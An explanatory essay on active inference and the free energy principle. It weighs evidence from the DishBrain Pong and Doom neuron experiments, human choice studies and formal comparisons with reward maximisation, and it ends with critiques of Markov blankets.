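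None of the control groups improved. The three main controls were 80 sessions in which the chip held nutrient fluid but no cells, 38 simulated sessions in which random noise moved the paddle, and 42 sessions in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not learn either. By the last fifteen minutes, both the mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than all three main control groups.

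The human cultures started out worse than the empty chips and the random noise, so part of their large improvement was recovery from a bad start. Kagan and colleagues suggest the cells may have been exploring at first. They say the learning was apparent within five minutes, but comparing the first five minutes with the rest cannot show exactly when it happened. The cultures also seemed to start afresh each session, with no robust improvement from one day to the next.

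The controls help to rule out some simple explanations. Electrical pulses sent to the cells could leak into the recordings and move the paddle by themselves. In pilot work, the researchers' first method of filtering out these pulses proved unreliable, so they instead ignored all motor activity during stimulation. If leakage had still been responsible, the empty chips should have improved too. More paddle movement does not explain the improvement either, because the paddle driven by random noise moved the most and played no better than the other controls.

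Because the ball restarted randomly, a fixed sequence of movements would not work. But a culture could do well just by linking each stimulated electrode to the right motor region. The experiment did not include a devaluation test, such as checking whether the cells would start to miss if the feedback were reversed after they had learned.

### Was unpredictability the cause?

In a follow-up experiment of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues changed the feedback.

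| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular burst | Random pulses, then a random restart | Rallies became longer |
| Silent | No extra signal | Silence, then a random restart | No significant improvement, but longer rallies than with no feedback by the last fifteen minutes |
| No feedback | No extra signal | The ball bounces off the wall and play continues | No improvement |

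The cells received information about the ball's position in all three conditions, so that information alone was not enough for learning.

The silent condition is an awkward case for the theory. Silence is perfectly predictable once it begins, like the dark room, so we might expect a culture that sought predictable input to miss on purpose. Kagan and colleagues reply that the random restart makes a miss less predictable overall than continued play. On their account, the random pulses produced more learning than silence because they were even less predictable.

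But the random pulses also had twice the voltage of the regular burst and lasted 40 times as long. The researchers chose the higher voltage because it should in theory make a cell fire whatever state it was in. The cells may therefore have been responding to the strength of the stimulation rather than its unpredictability. Researchers could test this by delivering equally strong pulses in a fixed pattern after every miss. The cultures should learn less than with random pulses if unpredictability is what matters, but about as much if strong stimulation works as a punishment.

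Another possibility, which Kagan and colleagues mention, is that the feedback changed the connections between cells directly. Rapid, regular firing can strengthen connections, and random stimulation may disrupt them. A culture would tend to keep the connections that had just produced a hit and lose those that had produced a miss, so it could improve without predicting anything. The researchers see this as a possible mechanism by which cells minimise free energy, but it would also fit a theory based on reward and punishment.

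Kagan and colleagues also wanted to measure surprise in the cells' own activity. They could not calculate it directly because nobody knows a culture's generative model, so they used entropy, a measure of how varied the activity was, as a substitute. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. However, random pulses could make activity more varied whatever the cells were trying to do. Silence after a miss raised entropy even more than random pulses did, although it produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues call these results supportive but not conclusive.

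A useful control would be to record the feedback from one culture's game and play it to a second culture. Both would receive the same stimulation, but only the first could influence it. If both changed in the same way, the stimulation would be responsible. Kagan and colleagues propose that future work test stimulation decoupled from the game. They also acknowledge that they did not randomise the experiments and that the investigators knew which condition they were running.

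### What changed in the recordings

In a later analysis, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) selected 30 recording sites to represent each culture and measured how strongly activity at those sites was correlated. Between the first and last two minutes of play, the average correlation rose and the network became less divided into separate clusters, but neither change occurred at rest.

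This shows that the network reorganised itself quickly. But the resting cultures received no stimulation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of learning from those of stimulation. The no-feedback cultures would be a better comparison, since they also received signals about the ball.

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, used a neural network to track how a culture's connections changed over time. They found that cultures played better when activity in their sensory and motor regions was more closely aligned. The original experiment had found a similar correlation. This makes sense because a culture has to link the two regions to play well, but it doesn't show whether the cells formed the link to avoid surprise or to avoid punishment.

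### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the title of the 2022 paper attracted more public criticism than the experiment did. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require feelings or conscious experience. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids the word because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

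*A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), signed by 30 researchers, set out to explain why many scientists had reacted negatively to the DishBrain paper despite enthusiastic media coverage. The DishBrain team replied in the same issue of the journal *Neuron*. They agreed that accurate communication is important, and wrote that they had taken care not to oversell their work and had made no claims about treatments or cures. They also invited other scientists to help agree on standard definitions.

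Researchers could accept the results without accepting the label. When the paper appeared, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the work was "super cool" but unsurprising, because networks of neurons in the brain learn and adapt to sensory input this way. She described the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses. The disagreement over the label therefore does not settle whether the cells improved in order to make their input predictable.

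### A simulated culture

In the 2023 paper that introduced inductive planning, Friston and colleagues simulated the experiment to try to clarify the terms. Their simulated agent played on a board of 5 by 6 squares and could see which squares were lit. It knew that the world moved through a repeating series of hidden states and that something could shift left, right or stay put. It did not know what any state looked like, or that the thing it could shift was a paddle. Whenever it missed the ball, its input became random.

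The agent learned by counting which observations went with which states. It missed the ball for the first 150 steps, then began to play rallies of up to seven hits. By then it had learned that missing led to states with unpredictable observations. These states had high ambiguity, one of the terms in expected free energy, so the agent chose movements that avoided them. Friston and colleagues did not give it any reward or tell it to hit the ball.

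The simulation shows one way the theory could explain the cultures' behaviour, but it relies on expected free energy and not on surprise alone. An agent with no preferred outcomes has a reason to avoid random input because it learns nothing from it, not because the input is surprising. In the real experiment, a miss made the input both surprising and uninformative, so the cultures' behaviour cannot show which property mattered.

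The agent did worse on a wider, shallower board, where it needed to start moving earlier. Its rallies there reached at most four hits. Friston and colleagues then gave it the intention of reaching states in which the paddle hits the ball, and had it work backwards from those states. It played fluently within about three minutes of simulated time.

They use these results to distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

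| Kind | How the agent chooses | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds to its current input without anticipating what its action will lead to | Thermostat |
| Sentient | It predicts what it would sense after each action and chooses accordingly | Possibly insects |
| Intentional | It chooses actions that lead towards a particular hidden state, which may be many steps away | Possibly mammals |

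"Sentient" here describes a way of choosing actions. This meaning is narrower than the 2022 paper's definition, because an agent can respond adaptively to its senses without predicting the results of its actions. The 2009 mountain car would count as reactive, because it did not compare possible futures.

Friston and colleagues suggest that the living cultures were sentient but not intentional. The cultures managed short rallies, like the first simulated agent, but never reached the fluent play of the second. This is weak evidence for either label. A culture with an intention might still play badly because it received coarse signals through only eight electrodes. A culture could also produce short rallies without predicting anything, if feedback strengthened useful connections. The simulation shows that planning one step ahead is enough for short rallies, but not that it is necessary. To support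 the distinction between reactive and sentient behaviour, the researchers would need to find something that a sentient culture could do and a reactive one could not.

### A comparison with reinforcement learning

Khajehnejad and colleagues (2025) compared the living cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks to maximise reward. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so they gave each algorithm 70. They trained 150 networks with each algorithm and repeated the comparison with three kinds of input: a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of the ball and paddle, and the ball's position alone.

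In the last fifteen minutes, or the equivalent part of the algorithms' training, both mouse and human cultures had more hits per rally than all three algorithms, whichever input the algorithms used. Only the cultures significantly lengthened their rallies or reduced their aces over time. The results for long rallies were less clear. One algorithm had significantly more of them than the human cultures when it received only the ball's position.

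When Khajehnejad and colleagues let the three deep reinforcement learning algorithms train on images for tens of thousands of games, all three eventually overtook the cultures. The cultures' advantage was therefore in learning from few examples. The researchers also tested a simulated active inference agent, which learned faster than the algorithms, but its performance depended heavily on its settings.

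The algorithms were disadvantaged by their input as well as by the small number of games. According to the paper's description, the image input showed only the difference between the last two frames, so a paddle that was not moving disappeared from view. The version with ball and paddle positions likewise supplied only the changes in them. The last version was meant to be closest to what the cells received, but it gave the ball's position on the board without the paddle's. The cells received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is what a player most needs to know.

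Khajehnejad and colleagues also chose algorithms that do not build a model of the world. They acknowledge that they could search only a limited range of settings, and that model-based methods can learn from fewer examples. They did not include DreamerV3 or BBF, the fast-learning methods that AXIOM's designers used for comparison. The cultures learned more in 70 games than these particular networks did, but the results do not show that minimising surprise was the reason.

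### Neurons and a trained network play Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. The character explored corridors and shot at enemies, but played like a beginner and often died. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system by pairing the neurons with a standard learning algorithm. The article explains the training in the same terms as the Pong experiment, with random signals after wrong moves and structured ones after right moves.

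The published code shows a more complicated arrangement. DOOM Neuron's *PPO training*, part of the project's documentation, describes the following steps:

1. A neural network called the encoder receives information about the game and chooses how to stimulate the cells.
2. The cells respond with electrical spikes.
3. The device counts the spikes in eight groups of electrodes.
4. Another trained program, the decoder, turns the eight counts into probabilities for 54 combinations of moving, turning and shooting.
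5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusts the encoder and decoder to earn more reward.

The cells therefore sit between two trained programs. In the Pong experiment, fixed rules determined how the ball's position reached the cells and how their activity moved the paddle. In Doom, the encoder can learn which stimulation produces a useful response and the decoder can learn which action each response should trigger, so performance could improve even if the cells never changed.

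The feedback also included rewards. The algorithm received 200 points for each kill, and the cells received their own burst of stimulation after one. An optional setting, off by default, added a reward for facing enemies. When the character took damage, the cells received rapid pulses followed by unpredictable stimulation. The software made these signals stronger when a reward or penalty was larger than expected, as described in *Feedback tuning*, another part of the documentation. "Surprise" there means a reward prediction error, not the improbability of what the cells sensed. Because the Doom demonstration combined unpredictability with reward from the start, it cannot test whether avoiding unpredictable input is enough to produce a goal.

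In *doom-neuron*, the published code and notes, Cole argues that the cells themselves learn. He reports that learning stopped when the decoder received zeros or random numbers instead of the cells' spikes, and that the reward kept improving after he froze the encoder. But replacing the spikes cuts the only connection between the game and the decoder, so learning should stop even if the cells only pass signals along. The decoder can also still learn when the encoder is frozen, and it does under the default settings.

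Scientific American reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells contributed something. They could have done so without learning, by transforming the encoder's signals in a way that helped the decoder. Khajehnejad and colleagues similarly point out that in other experiments where a trained program interprets a culture's activity, an improvement may come from the program and not from the cells.

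In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) describes a test by the trade magazine *R&D World* that ran the experiment's code without living cells. On the main computer, the agent passed a set score in 27 per cent of episodes with the software's normal signal, compared with 7 per cent when random noise replaced it and 8 per cent when there was no signal. The agent never killed an enemy. Buntz concludes that the decoder was not simply playing by itself, but that the test could not show whether neurons learn. Replacing the signal made performance worse even without living cells, so a similar drop in the full system would not be evidence that its cells had learned.

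In a better test, researchers would freeze both the encoder and the decoder after training and let new cultures play. Some cultures would receive feedback from their own games, and the rest would receive feedback recorded from other games. If only the cultures with their own feedback improved, the cells would have to be learning. Researchers could then remove the bursts for kills and other rewards, leaving only the unpredictable stimulation, to see whether the cells still improved.

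## Is minimising surprise the same as maximising reward?

The neurons in the Pong experiment may have been avoiding either unpredictable input or punishment. These explanations are hard to separate in theory as well, because a preference for an outcome and a reward for it contain nearly the same information, and a short calculation converts one into the other.

### Turning preferences into rewards

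In the two-door example, the preference distribution C gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent receives the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −2.30, as rewards. Each reward is the negative of the outcome's surprise under C, so maximising the expected reward is the same as minimising the average surprise under C.

To go the other way, a designer multiplies each reward R by a positive number β, takes the exponential, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

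C(o) = exp(βR(o)) / Σ exp(βR)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. If food is worth 1 and no food 0, the probability of food under C is 0.73 when β is 1, 0.90 when β is 2.2 and 0.99 when β is 4.6. Nuijten and de Vries used this method in their control tasks.

The translation adds a constant to every reward. This makes no difference if every course of action lasts equally long, but it matters if the agent can end the episode early. Log probabilities are never positive, so a shorter episode can score better, as SMiRL's designers feared in Tetris. The translation also fixes the scale of the rewards. Making every reward ten times larger doesn't change how a reward maximiser behaves, but it does change how an active inference agent behaves, because a larger β makes its preference stronger relative to its other motives.

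SMiRL explicitly turns surprise minimisation into reward maximisation by using a log probability as its reward. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that reinforcement learning can accommodate rewards that depend on the agent's history, as this one does, by moving the boundary between agent and environment, though they may seem different from rewards set by the environment. For instance, a modeller can treat hunger as part of the state that determines the reward, even though it seems to belong to the agent. SMiRL does something similar by giving the policy the contents of the record as an input.

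### A certain meal and a gamble

The equivalence holds for average surprise under C, but active inference agents usually minimise expected free energy. This contains a term called risk, which is the average surprise minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Subtracting the entropy can change the agent's choice.

| Option | Average surprise under C | Entropy of the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
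| Certain food | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 90% chance of food | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 50% chance of food | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

An agent whose reward is ln C expects a reward of −0.11 from the certain food and −0.33 from the 90 per cent chance, so it takes the certain food. An agent that minimises risk takes the gamble, because the gamble's probabilities match C exactly, and it rates certain food about as bad as a 74 per cent chance of food. The reward maximiser uses C to rank outcomes, while the risk minimiser tries to make each outcome occur as often as C specifies. Millidge draws the same distinction between objectives based on evidence and objectives based on divergence.

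The agent in this example can see whether it has food, so the information it gains by observing the outcome equals the outcome's entropy. It has something to learn only because it chose an action with a random result. In a world without hidden states, the term that makes an agent look for clues therefore makes it prefer unpredictable outcomes.

Matching can also appear when nothing is uncertain. If the agent can choose between food and no food, the scores are 0.11 and 2.30, and the softmax turns them back into probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities would choose no food one time in ten, while one that always takes the most probable action would always choose food.

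Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that minimising risk leads to risk-averse decisions, meaning that the agent avoids events it strongly disfavours. This is true of a disaster to which C gives a probability of one in a million, since a 1 per cent chance of it has a risk of 0.08 nats and safety has almost none. But the average surprise of the same gamble is 0.14 nats, so an agent with ln C as its reward would avoid it more strongly. Risk is average surprise minus entropy, and entropy is never negative, so a risk minimiser never penalises a gamble more than the corresponding reward maximiser does.

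### Do people prefer open outcomes?

If people minimise risk in this sense, they should choose the less predictable of two equally attractive lotteries. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested this with 20 students in Salzburg in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*. They asked the students not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of that student's ranking, so that nobody played for a favourite or for something they disliked.

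The students then made 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained between one and four different snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the computer picked one of each student's choices at random and played out that lottery for a real snack. In half the trials, the two lotteries had different numbers of snacks but similar expected utility, the economists' equivalent of expected reward.

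Suppose one lottery contains a single snack and the other contains four snacks that the student likes just as much. Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. The entropies are 0 and 1.39 nats, so a risk minimiser with a precision of 1 should choose the larger lottery 80 per cent of the time.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of expected utility, variance in utility (which economists call risk) and entropy on the choices of 20 students. All 20 favoured higher expected utility. Sixteen also favoured higher entropy, 14 of them significantly. The researchers then looked at trials in which their active inference model gave one lottery a probability of at least 70 per cent and the utility model gave it at most 55 per cent. The students chose that lottery 75 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had fitted both models to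 these same choices, which makes agreement more likely than it would be in new trials.

A comparison of the complete models also favoured active inference. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the active inference model did better for 15 students and the utility model for five. One student accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in total score, although the researchers compared the models across the group with a method designed to withstand outliers. When they assumed the same precision for every student instead of estimating it separately for each, the totals were almost equal, with the utility model slightly ahead.

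In a second experiment, 19 students chose between sets of colours and then saw a square in a colour from the set they chose. They also tended to choose the larger set, which suggests that the preference does not depend on food or any obvious benefit.

But the experiments cannot separate a preference for entropy from a preference for variety. Every item in a lottery was equally likely, so more entropy always meant more items. A better test would offer the same four snacks twice, once with equal chances and once with chances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent. This would change the entropy from 1.39 to 0.17 nats without changing the number of items. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the students as keeping their options open, but the students could not choose among the snacks later, so the larger lottery gave them no extra control.

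Three students significantly preferred lower entropy. Under the theory, people can differ in how strongly they prefer entropy, but higher entropy always makes a lottery more attractive, so these students are evidence that the theory doesn't describe everyone. A utility theorist could give each person a positive or negative taste for variety. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include entropy, but consider this ad hoc, whereas their own theory requires it.

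The title of *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* also needs careful reading. A person who minimised only average surprise under C would behave exactly like the utility maximiser. The term that improved the fit is the entropy, the average surprise of the outcome under the student's own prediction, and the students tended to choose more of it, which the paper calls an apparent paradox. The study tested matching against maximising, so the paper treats surprise minimisation as an extension of utility maximisation and not as its opposite.

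Two later studies of human choice use the word "surprise" but test other ideas. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) proposes that a large reward prediction error in either direction makes an outcome less valuable, so people should avoid options that often surprise them. This need not conflict with the snack experiment, because a lottery between equally liked snacks produces little reward prediction error. In *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, people made two decisions at once and had to work out which had caused which outcome. The study compared a model that used surprise to connect rewards to choices with four models that did not. It therefore does not test whether people prefer entropy.

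### When the two agree

The gap between matching and maximising closes as preferences become sharper. With C built from rewards, minimising risk is the same as maximising

expected reward + entropy / β

The entropy of two outcomes is at most 0.69 nats. This can make up for a loss of almost a third of a meal when β is 2.2, but less than a hundredth when β is 100. The ideal gamble also changes, from a 90 per cent chance of food to a practically certain one.

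*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a world with a finite number of states and a fixed number of time steps. The agent must know the rewards and the probabilities with which its actions lead from one state to another. If it cannot see the state directly, it must infer it exactly. As β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several sequences are equally rewarding, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy over future states minus the expected ambiguity of its observations.

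The proof needs a limit because a perfectly sharp preference C would give every unrewarded state a probability of zero, and any route through such a state would then have infinite risk. An agent that started some distance from its goal could not tell a good route from a bad one. By letting β grow, Da Costa and colleagues keep the ranking of routes while making the entropy term negligible.

The best fixed sequence of actions is not always the best way to behave, because a sequence such as "look, then open the left door" cannot change in response to what the agent finds along the way. Reinforcement learning researchers usually want a Bellman optimal policy, a rule that does at least as well as any other from every state and at every time. One way to find such a policy is backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed for chess in 1913. The planner first works out the best last action in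 every possible situation, then the best second-to-last action given those choices, and so on back to the present, so the resulting plan can depend on what the agent finds.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard form of active inference, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal when it plans further. Sophisticated inference, which works out the best later action for each situation the agent might face, is optimal over any finite number of steps. In the limit of sharp preferences, it becomes backward induction. This is consistent with its advantage over fixed sequences in the harder maze described earlier.

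Real agents often don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they have to learn how the world works and because the usual program for sophisticated inference approximates its beliefs to save computation. The theorem also describes the case in which the features specific to active inference matter least. It shows that a designer can build a reward maximiser within active inference, but an agent with moderate preferences still differs from a reward maximiser.

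### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own way of treating action as Bayesian inference, called control as inference. For each time step, the designer adds a yes-or-no variable to the agent's model that indicates whether the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it must have taken.

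With ln C as the reward, a step that ends with food has a 0.9 probability of being optimal, and one without food has a 0.1 probability. The agent scores a plan by the average logarithm of this probability, which gives −0.11 for certain food and −0.33 for the gamble. If it chooses each plan with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, it takes the certain food 55 per cent of the time. An active inference agent that chooses the same way takes it only 47 per cent of the time, because the gamble's entropy raises the gamble's score.

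*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the difference to where each method puts the goal. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and attaches the goal to it as an extra variable. Active inference instead biases the agent's prior probabilities for its observations. To see whether this mattered, Millidge and colleagues wrote a version of active inference that put the bias in the link from states to observations. The information gain disappeared, and the objective became the one control as inference uses when the agent can see the state.

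The two methods therefore explore differently. Control as inference usually includes a bonus for varied actions, so its agents try things at random. Active inference agents seek out observations that will change their beliefs. In the two-door example, a random explorer might find the clue by chance, but it wouldn't look for the clue for its information alone.

The methods are closer than this contrast suggests. In a world with hidden states, the control as inference objective also penalises ambiguity, as does expected free energy when written as risk plus ambiguity. If both agents have the same freedom to vary their actions, they differ only in the entropy of the outcomes, the term that made the agent gamble on its meal. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) also derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control with partial observations. How the methods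 differ therefore depends on which version of each one compares.

### A reward for learning something

Standard reinforcement learning attaches rewards to states of the world and actions, but information gain also depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose two agents read the same clue about which of two doors the food is behind, but one of them already knows. That agent gains no information and the other gains 0.69 nats, although the state of the world and the action are identical.

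A designer could get round this by counting the agent's beliefs as part of the state, as researchers have long done for problems with hidden states. The usual reward for a belief is then an average, so an agent that is 50 per cent sure of each door expects a reward halfway between the two. But information gain isn't an average either. An agent already certain of "left" or "right" gains nothing from the clue, so averaging the two cases would give zero for an unsure agent too, even though the clue does inform it. To include information gain, the designer has to define a reward directly on beliefs. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, notes that such rewards already exist in problems where the aim is to reduce uncertainty, such as exploring an area.

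An agent that plans well may not need a special reward for gathering information. A reward maximiser that foresees how it will use its observations looks at a clue whenever the clue is worth the delay, as in the earlier example where the agent could open only one door. Wei uses the term "value of information" for the extra reward the agent can expect from looking.

Wei compares this ideal planner with two others. One chooses a plan as if it would never learn anything on the way, although it does update its beliefs once it acts. The other plans in the same way but adds information gain to its reward, as standard active inference does. The question is how much reward each of them might lose compared with the ideal planner. The upper limits on the loss are

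without information gain: B + (K + 1) I × γR / (1 − γ)²

with information gain: the same − (K + 1) I / (1 − γ)

Here I is the average information gain under the ideal policy, R is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. K limits how far the planner's experience can differ from the ideal planner's, and B is a term that both share.

The bonus for information therefore partly makes up for the planner's failure to foresee what it will learn, which gives a better guarantee. The improvement is modest when the future matters a great deal. With R = 1, the number multiplying (K + 1) I falls from 90 to 80 when γ = 0.9, and from 9,900 to 9,800 when γ = 0.99. A smaller upper bound on the loss also does not prove that the agent actually loses less.

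The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the preferences are strong enough for the reward from a new observation to outweigh the loss of later information. Another is that the agents gain at least 2 nats of information at every step, about as much as identifying one of seven equally likely possibilities. The clue at the two doors provides only 0.69 nats. Wei acknowledges that the assumptions are conservative and that in many tasks the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, which makes all three planners behave much the same.

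The information term has a different effect in sophisticated inference. There the agent already foresees how it will use its observations, so the term makes it value information beyond its practical use. With a reward of 1 for food and β at 2.2, the agent would give up almost a third of a meal to learn the result of a coin toss that made no difference to it. Wei warns that such an agent may become distracted unless the designer makes the preference strong enough.

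Animals sometimes give up food for information they cannot use. Gershman describes a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between food that always came and food that came half the time. The pigeons preferred the uncertain food if a coloured light signalled in advance whether it was coming, even though they could not act on the signal. When the lights were uninformative, the pigeons strongly preferred the certain food. Ordinary planning for reward does not explain this, but an added reward for gaining information could.

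But people also avoid information. Gershman cites evidence that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. A bonus that always favours learning would make the test more attractive. Gershman instead proposes an agent that seeks pleasant surprises (positive reward prediction errors) and avoids unpleasant ones, so it looks for information when its expectations are too low and avoids it when they are too high. This theory explains both findings with a quantity calculated from reward, so a liking for useless information is not in itself evidence for active inference.

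### Which account is more basic?

Supporters of active inference argue that reward maximisation is a special case of their theory. Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague made an early version of this argument in a 2012 paper subtitled "Optimal control without cost functions", which replaced costs and rewards with prior beliefs about where the agent will end up. The theorem about sharp preferences partly supports their claim, because removing the entropy term from active inference leaves a reward maximiser.

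*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* makes a more ambitious argument that starts from physics and assumes no goal. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues describe an agent and its environment as one random process. They assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment would determine everything the agent senses and does. They define the agent's predictions as what is likely to happen given a course of action, and its preferences as what is likely to happen overall. It follows that the expected free energy of a course of action equals the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Such agents therefore tend to choose actions with low expected free energy, and any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies the assumptions behaves the same way as some active inference agent.

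Suppose, for example, that an animal goes to the river 90 per cent of the time and to the forest 10 per cent, and always arrives where it set out to go. By definition, its preferences are 0.9 for the river and 0.1 for the forest. Going to the river has an expected free energy of 0.11 nats (−ln 0.9), and going to the forest has 2.30 nats (−ln 0.1). These scores restate the frequencies used to calculate them. If the animal had gone to the forest 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation would have given it the opposite preference.

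The derivation can therefore apply to every precise agent without predicting what any of them will do. It predicts behaviour only if someone specifies the preferences independently of the behaviour to be explained. The assumption of precision may also fail. Wei calls it an open question whether real environments satisfy a related condition, that future actions and future observations are equally uncertain.

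Reward theorists can claim to explain a similar range of behaviour. Wei cites the complete class theorem from statistics, which on one reading means that for any choices and any reward function, there are some prior beliefs under which the choices are optimal. We can't show that either theory is more basic by using it to redescribe everything the other explains. It is better to compare specific versions that make their predictions in advance, as in the snack experiment, where a model with a fixed utility for each snack and a model with a preference for entropy predicted different choices.

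The argument that active inference is reward maximisation under another name rests largely on how people build the agents. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that the preference distribution, C, works much like an ad hoc reward function in computer models, where someone chooses which outcomes are good and enters the numbers. Kiefer adds that the theory does not require a separate preference distribution, since an agent can use a single model for prediction and preference, as in the derivation from physics. The objection also applies only in part to an agent that learns its preferences, such as the infant with the self-prior, because nobody enters the final numbers.

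Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that active inference would free designers from engineering rewards. In one example, a laboratory assistant must finish an enzyme test quickly, but the sample unexpectedly turns acidic. An agent that rewards speed might add a strong base at once and splash corrosive liquid. Adding penalties for such accidents would require the designers to foresee everything that could go wrong. Wen's active inference agent has the preferences "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" and "maintain enzyme integrity" in C, so it measures the acidity before carefully adding the base.

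But the designers had to foresee the spill and the damaged enzyme to put them in C. If they had left out the spill, C would give the agent no more reason to avoid it than a reward function with the same omission. Measuring first gives the agent an advantage over one that ignores its own uncertainty. A reward maximiser that took its uncertainty into account when planning would also measure first, if the penalty for an accident was large enough to justify the delay.

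## Are the goals in the agent or in the observer's description?

A programmer can open the code of an agent that minimises expected free energy, find its preference distribution and change it. But according to the free energy principle, an observer can describe any system that persists as if it minimised free energy, whether or not anything inside the system calculates it. As Friston notes in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, the founding papers on the principle are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to". If a goal comes only from this kind of description, we may learn little from it about how the system works.

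### Boundaries and characteristic states

To apply the principle, a theorist divides the world into four sets of states. Internal states belong to the system and external states to its surroundings. Sensory and active states lie between them. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. In a bacterium, the theorist can treat the cell surface as the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it as the active states. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket if an observer who knows them learns nothing more about the internal states by looking at the external ones.

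The system must also settle into a steady state, in which the share of time it spends in each condition stays constant over the long run. Its characteristic states are the conditions it occupies most. If we treat these shares as probabilities, characteristic states are unsurprising by definition, so a system that keeps returning to them looks as if it were keeping its surprise low. Each state of the blanket also corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so an observer can pair the two and read the internal state as a belief about the surroundings. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, conclude that anything with these properties can be "construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference", and they refer to the "goal states" that its steady state encodes.

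A stone has a surface and lasts a long time, so the description seems to fit it, at least roughly. Suppose a stone in a garden has an average temperature of 12 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C. After a frost cools it to 2 °C, its surprise is 2 nats above the minimum, and the surprise falls as the morning air warms the stone. An observer could say that the stone's goal is 12 °C. But if someone moves it to a greenhouse where its temperature averages 25 °C with the same spread, the surprise at 12 °C rises to 3.4 nats above the minimum, even though the stone works the same way as before. A healthy mouse would keep its body at about the same temperature in both places. The steady state describes a system and its surroundings together, so it does not show which of them keeps the temperature where it is.

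Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues for treating the models in this theory as scientists' instruments rather than as something organisms themselves use. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, defend the free energy principle against the charge that its users confuse a map with the territory. But a physicist can properly use this kind of model to describe a stone that contains no model, so their defence doesn't show that organisms use the models themselves.

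Friston and colleagues themselves call the general derivation "just a theoretical exercise". They are more interested in the practical case, where a researcher writes down a generative model and builds a system that follows it. The priors in that model define the steady state. A built agent's goal therefore produces its characteristic behaviour, whereas an observer of a stone reads a goal into behaviour already observed.

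### Does every persisting system have such a boundary?

Critics have also questioned the mathematics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the version Friston published in 2013 and found that different papers defined a Markov blanket in two ways that are not equivalent. One rules out direct influence between inside and outside, and the other requires the statistical separation described above.

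The stone shows that a system can satisfy one definition but not another. Its core and the air affect each other only through the surface, but the core retains heat from earlier in the day. Measuring the core may therefore tell an observer something about the air that the current surface temperature does not. Biehl and colleagues give a mathematical example with one internal, one external, one sensory and one active quantity. The internal and external quantities have no direct link, but the example's figures imply a correlation of 0.15 between them after controlling for the sensory and active quantities.

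Biehl and colleagues also disproved Friston's free energy lemma, which was meant to show that the internal states encode beliefs about the outside and that the system's motion lowers the free energy of those beliefs. In some systems no suitable beliefs exist, and where they do exist they can be arbitrarily far from the correct Bayesian ones. Later versions of the principle avoid this objection by attaching beliefs to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. But anyone who knows the blanket's state can work out that most likely internal state, so Biehl and colleagues doubt that the inside of the system can be said to hold the belief.

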